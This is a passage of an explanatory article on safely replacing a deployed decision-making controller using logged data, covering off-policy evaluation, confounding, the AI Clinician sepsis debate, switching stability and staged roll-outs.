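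One simulation modelled a film service with 800 old films and 200 new ones, using half a million logged recommendations and 30 runs for each of seven current policies. Safe OPG never fell below the safety limit, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the current policy was much worse than choosing at random. Importance sampling gives actions that are missing from the log a value of zero, so recommending any new film appears to lower performance.

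The extended method, DEPSUE, deploys a few policies in succession and lets each one use the surplus that earlier policies built up above the limit, like the reserve in conservative exploration. From the second deployment on, the guarantee therefore covers the running average rather than each policy.

Kiyohara and colleagues compared the methods on a collection of documents with 10,000 possible labels, of which 2,000 counted as new. The table shows results for the worst and best of their three current policies. Values are relative to the current policy, and a violation is a run that ended below the limit.

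| Current policy | Method | Violations in 30 runs | Value | Share of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No safety limit | 30 | 0.837 | 16.7% |
| Poor | 5% random new labels | 0 | 0.992 | 5.0% |
| Poor | Safe OPG, one deployment | 0 | 1.094 | 9.1% |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 | 1.032 | 10.8% |
| Near-optimal | No safety limit | 30 | 0.563 | 13.1% |
| Near-optimal | 5% random new labels | 0 | 0.978 | 5.0% |
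| Near-optimal | Safe OPG, one deployment | 0 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, five deployments | 2 | 0.968 | 2.4% |

Learning without a limit was clearly a bad idea here. With a poor current policy, the gradual method worked well and tried more new labels than the simple rule, which chose a random new label 5 per cent of the time. With a near-optimal policy, the simple rule did better on all three measures: no violations instead of two, a slightly higher value and twice as many new labels. The paper states that DEPSUE met the constraint perfectly, but the two runs with violations contradict this. When the current policy is already good, the gradual method can build up little margin over it, so the 5 per cent rule may be the better choice for a mature service.

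### What does a refusal cost?

A wrong adoption is easier to detect than a wrong refusal. If the operator of the two-action system replaces the incumbent, which has a success rate of 0.54, with a controller whose rate is 0.40, the operator can evaluate the new controller on its own data, without importance weights. After about 130 decisions, there is a 95 per cent chance of showing that it is worse, and the mistake has lost about 18 successes. With an incumbent that picks B once in a thousand decisions, waiting for the 47,387 decisions in the table loses about 8,500 successes, and the operator can't see from the log that anything is wrong.

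The calculation assumes that someone is monitoring the new controller and can restore the old one at once, and that any harm is ordinary rather than disastrous. A controller that causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions would probably look fine after 130 decisions. Laroche and colleagues consider software on many separate devices that nobody can update quickly, and crops and medical treatments whose results take years. In these cases, a bad controller could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed, so a strict test is worth the delays it causes.

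The quality of the incumbent also matters. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, Laroche and colleagues found that an ordinary learner with no safety rule did best on average and was among the safest, since almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious on these problems until the logs grew large. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. So a strict test gives up the most improvement when the incumbent is bad, which is also when a new controller is least likely to be worse. An error level of 5 per cent that suits a well-tuned incumbent may be far too strict when the incumbent is a crude formula.

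## How can a controller pass the test and still do worse in use?

The error level $\delta$ accounts only for the risk that the logged episodes are misleading by chance. The test also relies on assumptions about how the data were generated. If one of these is false, a longer log can increase the test's confidence in a wrong answer. Missing coverage and model bias have this effect, but an evaluator with full coverage and no model can also give a wrong answer. Sengupta points out that a false assumption removes a guarantee without making its conclusion false. The candidate may still be better, but the operator no longer has a limit on the chance that it isn't.

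### The system has changed since the log

Suppose that in the two-action example, B's success rate falls steadily from 90 to 50 per cent over the 1,000 logged decisions, while A's stays at 50. B still averages 70 per cent over the log, so the evaluator again estimates values of 0.68 for the candidate and 0.54 for the incumbent. The candidate passes the paired test about 93 per cent of the time, but by the day of the replacement the two controllers are equally good. If B's success rate keeps falling at the same pace for another 1,000 decisions, the candidate ends up succeeding 14 per cent of the time, when the incumbent would have succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

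*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) tests a forecast instead of a past average. For each logged episode, the method uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have scored at that time. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to a chosen future episode. It does the same for the current policy, whose future performance is also unknown. The candidate takes over only if the lower bound on its forecast is higher than the upper bound on the current policy's. Each bound uses half the error level.

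The margins come from a method called the wild bootstrap. The program keeps the fitted curve, randomly flips the signs of some episodes' deviations from it, fits a new curve to the altered data and records how far the forecast moves. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the movements gives the margin. The method allows for some episodes being much noisier than others, which is common when several past policies produced the log.

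Chandak and colleagues tried this on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. They compared it with a test that assumes nothing changes, and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm. Both tests had an error level of 5 per cent.

| Speed of change | Worse than the safe policy, forecasting test | Worse, ordinary test | Worse, forecast without a test |
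|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when the change was slow, because faster change made the estimates more variable, which widened the test's confidence intervals and led it to keep the old policy more often. The forecasting test's error rate stayed near 5 per cent but went slightly over it at the higher speeds. Its guarantee holds only as the log grows infinitely long, and it reuses test data. When nothing changed, it also gained less than the ordinary test, 0.62 against 0.85.

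A forecast needs more data than an average to be equally precise. When a straight line is fitted to an evenly spaced log, the variance of its estimate at the end of the log is four times that of a plain average. Half a log's length into the future, the variance is 13 times that of the average.

The method also assumes that each policy's value follows a smooth curve. Slow change in the system itself does not ensure this. If the next-state probabilities change by at most $\epsilon_P$ between episodes and the expected rewards by at most $\epsilon_R$, Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's value can still change by up to

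$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P+\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

from one episode to the next. At the hotel's discount of 0.98 and with rewards up to 1, a daily change of 0.001 in the probabilities lets the value move by 2.45 a day, on a scale that ends at 50.

A smooth curve cannot predict a sudden change, such as one caused by a replaced valve or a broken sensor. The method also assumes that the changes would happen whichever controller was running. This is true of a heating season, but not of a valve that wears out because the new controller moves it more.

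### The log omits the reason for an action

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which ones. The doctors can tell, and they give a drug to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. The drug raises survival from 50 to 60 per cent in severe cases and from 90 to 95 per cent in mild ones. Half of all patients get the drug, so the doctors appear to choose by coin toss to an evaluator who has only the records.

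| Policy | Survival estimated from the records | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| The doctors' policy | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Always give the drug | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order. Untreated patients survived more often because most of them were only mildly ill. A replacement test on these records would lead to stopping the treatment, and using records from a million patients would not change the result.

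Severity is a confounder in this example because it affects both the action and the outcome. A software incumbent avoids the problem if the log includes everything the software used. The problem returns if a caretaker sometimes overrides the heating because he knows a large meeting is coming. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, say that even automated systems in technology companies often depend on information that nobody logs.

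*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag tested this problem in a sepsis simulator, hiding the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. Weighted importance sampling and a learned model both overestimated the resulting policy's performance, which was poor when they ran the policy in the simulator.

Without more information, no estimator can correct for an arbitrary hidden cause. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden facts had only a limited influence on the logged decisions. The operator sets the limit, and the program computes the lowest value the candidate could have, given that limit and the data. If hidden facts can affect every decision, the possible bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and even a small influence makes the bounds useless.

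The bounds are much tighter if only one decision has a hidden cause. In sepsis, Namkoong and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for the first choice of antibiotics. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay that choice, but they assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, their bounds could be used to identify the better policy even with meaningful amounts of confounding. But an expert has to judge whether only one decision had a hidden cause and how strongly that cause influenced it, because neither can be determined from the data.

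### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such an evaluation concerns the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained its policy on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The system represents each patient's condition as one of 750 states. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

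Komorowski and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into states in 500 different ways and trained a policy for each grouping on four fifths of the data. They evaluated all 500 policies on the remaining fifth, using weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap, and kept the one with the highest 95 per cent lower bound. Choosing this way favours a policy whose estimate is high by chance, but they then evaluated the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

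Without discounting, these values correspond to mortality of about 8 and 22 per cent. Such a large gain from adjusting two existing treatments would be remarkable, and Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Testing on the second set of hospitals guards against a lucky choice of policy, but not against hidden causes, because doctors there also see things that the records omit.

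*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had examined the same kind of problem on similar data a few months earlier. Three members of the AI Clinician team were co-authors. The learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. These patients usually receive aggressive treatment and often die anyway, and the log has almost no examples of leaving them untreated, so the algorithm estimated that a rarely tried option might work better.

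The learned policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random starting point of the program that grouped patients into 100 states, the new policies matched the first on just 26 per cent of treatment choices. A weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but a weighted estimate that used no model showed no advantage.

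One reason is that few patients receive the whole sequence of treatments that a new policy would choose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy. They conclude that such data are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

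Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would have treated differently, so difficult cases in which the patient died count against the doctors but not against the AI. They also trained their own version, which recommended no treatment while one patient's blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

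Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single chosen example. They argued that the no-drug policy scored well because the evaluation counted only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest, and that the AI's policy couldn't have the same bias because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did.

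The objection to the attempted reproduction is fair. The explanation of the no-drug score is less reassuring, because it implies that the evaluator can greatly overrate a policy when sicker patients receive different treatment. The AI's policy gives more vasopressors, but its estimate could have a similar error, because it also depends mostly on patients who happened to get the recommended doses.

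Komorowski and colleagues also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. That is weak coverage for a sequence of decisions. Even if doctors had chosen the recommended action half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it 14 times in a row, and 14 is roughly the average number of decisions per patient in the data. The study's model of the patients predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent under the doctors' treatment, almost exactly the actual 22.5, but this match doesn't test the model's predictions for the AI's treatment.

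Later experiments studied how AI advice affects doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical care physicians' choices with expert ratings and estimated the value of the AI's recommended treatments from held-out records. Neither experiment can show whether following the AI's policy would save lives.

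### The system reacts to the new controller

A candidate that turns the heating down early in the afternoon may appear to save energy in any evaluation based on the building's log. But a few weeks after the switch, the occupants bring in electric heaters, and the building uses more energy than before. The log could not have included this response, because nobody needed an electric heater under the incumbent.

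Wang and colleagues, whose judge picked none of the best policies in 51 of 90 simulated cases, write $\mathcal M[\pi]$ for the world as it becomes once policy $\pi$ is running. The true gain from replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ is

$$\Delta_*=J(\pi';\mathcal M[\pi'])-J(\pi;\mathcal M[\pi])$$

where $J$ is a policy's value in a given world. An evaluation from the incumbent's log at best estimates $J(\pi';\mathcal M[\pi])-J(\pi;\mathcal M[\pi])$, the gain if the world did not react. Wang and colleagues use the term "improvement fidelity" for how well a judge's predicted gains match the true ones, for the changes that a learner actually proposes.

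The reaction can take time to appear. In one group of simulations of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, 2.5 per cent of the candidates that the judge had rated as improvements turned out to be worse than the incumbent when opponents had one step to adapt. After eight steps, 51.7 per cent were worse. An operator who tests a candidate against opponents that have barely adapted could therefore see a real improvement that later disappears.

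The proposed remedy, PIVOT-KG, runs a small number of resource-intensive evaluations on the candidates for which the result is most likely to change the decision. It starts with the gain predicted for every candidate by a judge that uses few resources. It uses separate calibration cases to estimate how large the errors in these predictions usually are and which candidates' errors tend to be correlated. It then chooses the candidate whose evaluation should most reduce the expected loss from a wrong choice, relative to the resources it requires.

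In each evaluation, the program runs the incumbent and the candidate from the same starting state, with the same random events and initial opponents, and lets the world respond to each. It uses the difference between the two results to update the estimated gain for that candidate and for any others with related errors. When the budget runs out, the program picks the candidate with the highest estimated gain, or keeps the incumbent if no estimated gain is above zero.

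PIVOT-KG helped most clearly in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator. With eight candidates and four resource-intensive evaluations, it reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong candidate to 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when candidates were picked for evaluation at random. It also helped in Leduc poker but made almost no difference in a simpler poker game. Two earlier HighwayEnv experiments, with fewer candidates and two evaluations, showed no clear benefit, and random selection did better in one secondary comparison.

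All the experiments were simulations. PIVOT-KG has no error level and adopts the candidate with the highest estimated gain even if the evidence is weak, so an operator who wants to limit wrong adoptions needs a separate test. The matched runs are hard to reproduce outside a simulator because nobody can repeat the same week in a real building with a different controller. Switching controllers on alternate days doesn't solve this if the reaction is slow, since occupants who buy heaters because of the new controller can also use them on the old controller's days. Testing the controllers in separate, similar buildings would give a better comparison.

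A strong reaction can also disrupt later rounds of learning. Sengupta cites a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues showing that, under certain conditions, a policy repeatedly retrained on the data it produces will stabilize if the data change only a little when the policy changes. But the final policy may not be the best one, or even better than the original.

### The reward or the records are wrong

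If a building's only thermometer hangs beside a radiator, a candidate controller can earn a high comfort reward while the far side of the room stays cold. A test that is valid for the recorded reward may therefore still lead to the adoption of a controller that nobody wants. In medicine, the 2019 guidelines warn that rewarding only blood-pressure targets could lead to excessive doses of vasopressors.

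A longer-term reward can miss short-term harms. Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for optimising survival alone, because this gave the controller no direct signal about dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve short-term measures can reduce long-term survival. Combining a long-term reward with separate limits on short-term harms can address both concerns, but only for harms that the designer measures.

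The set of actions available to a learner can also distort the result. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learner decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation far more often than doctors did. It had learned which patients needed more care but had no other way to provide it. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

Errors in the recorded action probabilities are harder to see. Suppose B succeeds only 45 per cent of the time in the two-action system, so the candidate's value is 0.455 and the incumbent's is 0.49. The incumbent picks B with probability 0.20, but a software error causes 0.16 to be recorded. Each use of B then gets a weight of 5.6 instead of 4.5, which raises the candidate's estimated value to 0.55 and makes it appear clearly better than the incumbent when it is actually worse.

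The operator can detect this error by checking the average weight, which should be about 1. Here it is 1.22, about three standard errors too high for a log of 1,000 decisions. The operator can also compare the recorded probabilities with how often the incumbent chose each action. Both checks can miss errors that cancel out, for example if the software records B's probability too low in the morning and too high in the afternoon.

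When nobody recorded the probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that better-calibrated estimates led to more accurate estimates of a new policy's value. Estimates are well calibrated when actions given a probability of 20 per cent occur about 20 per cent of the time. In the hospital example, though, a perfectly calibrated estimate of 50 per cent for every patient led to the wrong conclusion. Chandak and colleagues warn that using estimated probabilities in their test may also raise its rate of unsafe adoptions.

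Someone may also alter the data on purpose. Ozisik and Thomas showed in 2020 that some safe learning algorithms are extremely sensitive to a few corrupted records. In the ten-decision example, an episode with ten B's has a weight of 3.4 million. Three such fake episodes with full returns, in a log of 1,000, are enough for the candidate to pass the t-test, whatever its true value. Capping the weights limits the influence of each false record, but an attacker who adds enough of them can still change the result.

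### The switch itself causes trouble

Off-policy evaluation estimates how the candidate performs when it controls a whole episode, not when it takes over partway through, from a state the incumbent reached.

Even a single switch can cause a jolt. A PID controller stores a running sum of past temperature errors, and this sum may hold the valve 40 per cent open on a cold day. A replacement that starts with an empty memory may close the valve to 10 per cent and let the room cool before it recovers. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which sets the new controller's memory so that its first command matches the old controller's last one. Setting the memory this way may be hard if the new controller is a neural network.

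Repeated switching can do more damage. Two controllers can each bring a system back to its target when running alone, yet make it unstable when they alternate. Suppose $x$ is the error in the room temperature and $y$ the error in the water temperature, and the two controllers change these errors at each step as follows:

$$\text{controller 1: } (x,y)\to(0.5x+2y,\;0.5y)\qquad \text{controller 2: } (x,y)\to(0.5x,\;2x+0.5y)$$

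Starting from $x=0$ and $y=1$, controller 1 alone first raises $x$ to 2, but both errors then shrink towards zero. If the controllers take turns, $y$ is 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four, and it keeps growing. This happens because each controller temporarily increases one error while reducing the other, and the switch comes when that increase is largest.

Control theory offers two standard remedies. One is a minimum dwell time, which means that every controller must stay in use long enough for its temporary errors to fade. In this example, five steps are enough, because over any stay of at least five steps the combined error shrinks by at least 37 per cent. More generally, suppose that under either controller the error after time $t$ is at most $Me^{-\lambda t}$ times its starting size. The system is then stable if every stay is longer than

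$$\tau=\frac{\ln M}{\lambda}$$

$M$ measures how large the temporary increase can be, and $\lambda$ measures how fast it fades. An operator can calculate both for simple linear systems, but rarely knows them for a learned controller. Replacing the controller nightly usually leaves plenty of time for the increase to fade. The danger is greater when an automatic safeguard can switch back and forth every few minutes. In that case, a dwell time also delays the removal of a bad controller.

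The other remedy, hysteresis switching, prevents changes over small differences. The system keeps a score for each controller, such as its accumulated prediction or control error, and switches only when another controller's score is lower by a set margin. With a 5 per cent margin, a controller with a score of 100 stays in use until another has a score below 95. Switching eventually stops if there are finitely many controllers, the scores can only rise, and at least one score stays below some limit. But the final controller may still perform poorly, because a score computed from another controller's data can have all the errors already described.

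### Catching a bad replacement

The easiest precaution is shadow running, in which the software logs the candidate's commands without carrying them out. This can reveal missing inputs, software errors and commands that an engineer would consider absurd, but not the effects the commands would have, such as how occupants would react.

In a limited roll-out, the new controller handles a small, randomly chosen share of cases. Because the choice is random, hidden causes cannot distort the comparison, and both controllers face the same current conditions. If the new controller handles 5 per cent of decisions, detecting the drop from 0.54 to 0.40 in the earlier example takes 2,600 decisions instead of 130, but loses no more successes because the new controller still makes only 130 of them. The comparison works only if one case doesn't affect another, and some reactions appear only when everyone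 has the new controller.

| Cause of failure | Shadow running | Randomised limited roll-out | Monitoring the reward after full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions have changed | only if the operator repeats the evaluation on new data | detects it for current conditions | detects a decline, but not its cause |
| Hidden causes | no | yes | if the loss is large |
| Reaction to the controller | no | only if it occurs on a small scale | once the reaction has happened |
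| Reward omits a harm | only if an expert spots a strange command | only with other measurements | no |
| Wrong action probabilities | can reveal a faulty log | yes | if the loss is large |
| Unstable switching | no | if the trial includes switches | possibly too late |

If the new controller's average return after full adoption is clearly below the lower bound that let it pass the test, some assumption behind the test was probably false. Anyone who makes this comparison every day needs an anytime-valid test.

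Performance may also drop because of a cold month that would have hurt any controller. Letting the incumbent make a randomly chosen 5 per cent of decisions allows the two controllers to be compared over the same period. If the new controller averages 0.14 more successes per decision, this lowers the overall average by 0.007.

Monitoring can't detect a problem until outcomes arrive. If the measure is survival after 90 days, a hospital that starts ten treatments a day will have treated 900 patients before the first result. A system can also be in wide use before anyone checks it independently. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in independent validation, a widely deployed sepsis alarm detected only 33 per cent of cases and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. The alarm doesn't choose treatments, but a controller's weaknesses could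 go unnoticed in the same way.

An operator can return to the incumbent only if a copy has been kept, the sensors and valves still work with it, and it can recover from the state in which the new controller left the system. If conditions have changed, the incumbent's past record may no longer apply. Operators can prepare by keeping the incumbent running in shadow mode and practising the switch back while both controllers work well.

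Sometimes restoring the old controller doesn't restore the old situation. Occupants keep their electric heaters, opponents remember what they have learned, and a worn-out battery stays worn out. The extreme case is a new dosing rule under which patients die. When a rollback can't undo the harm, the operator has to limit it by introducing the new controller to one group at a time. Each group must be small enough that the operator could accept the harm, and the wait before the next group must be long enough for the harm to show.
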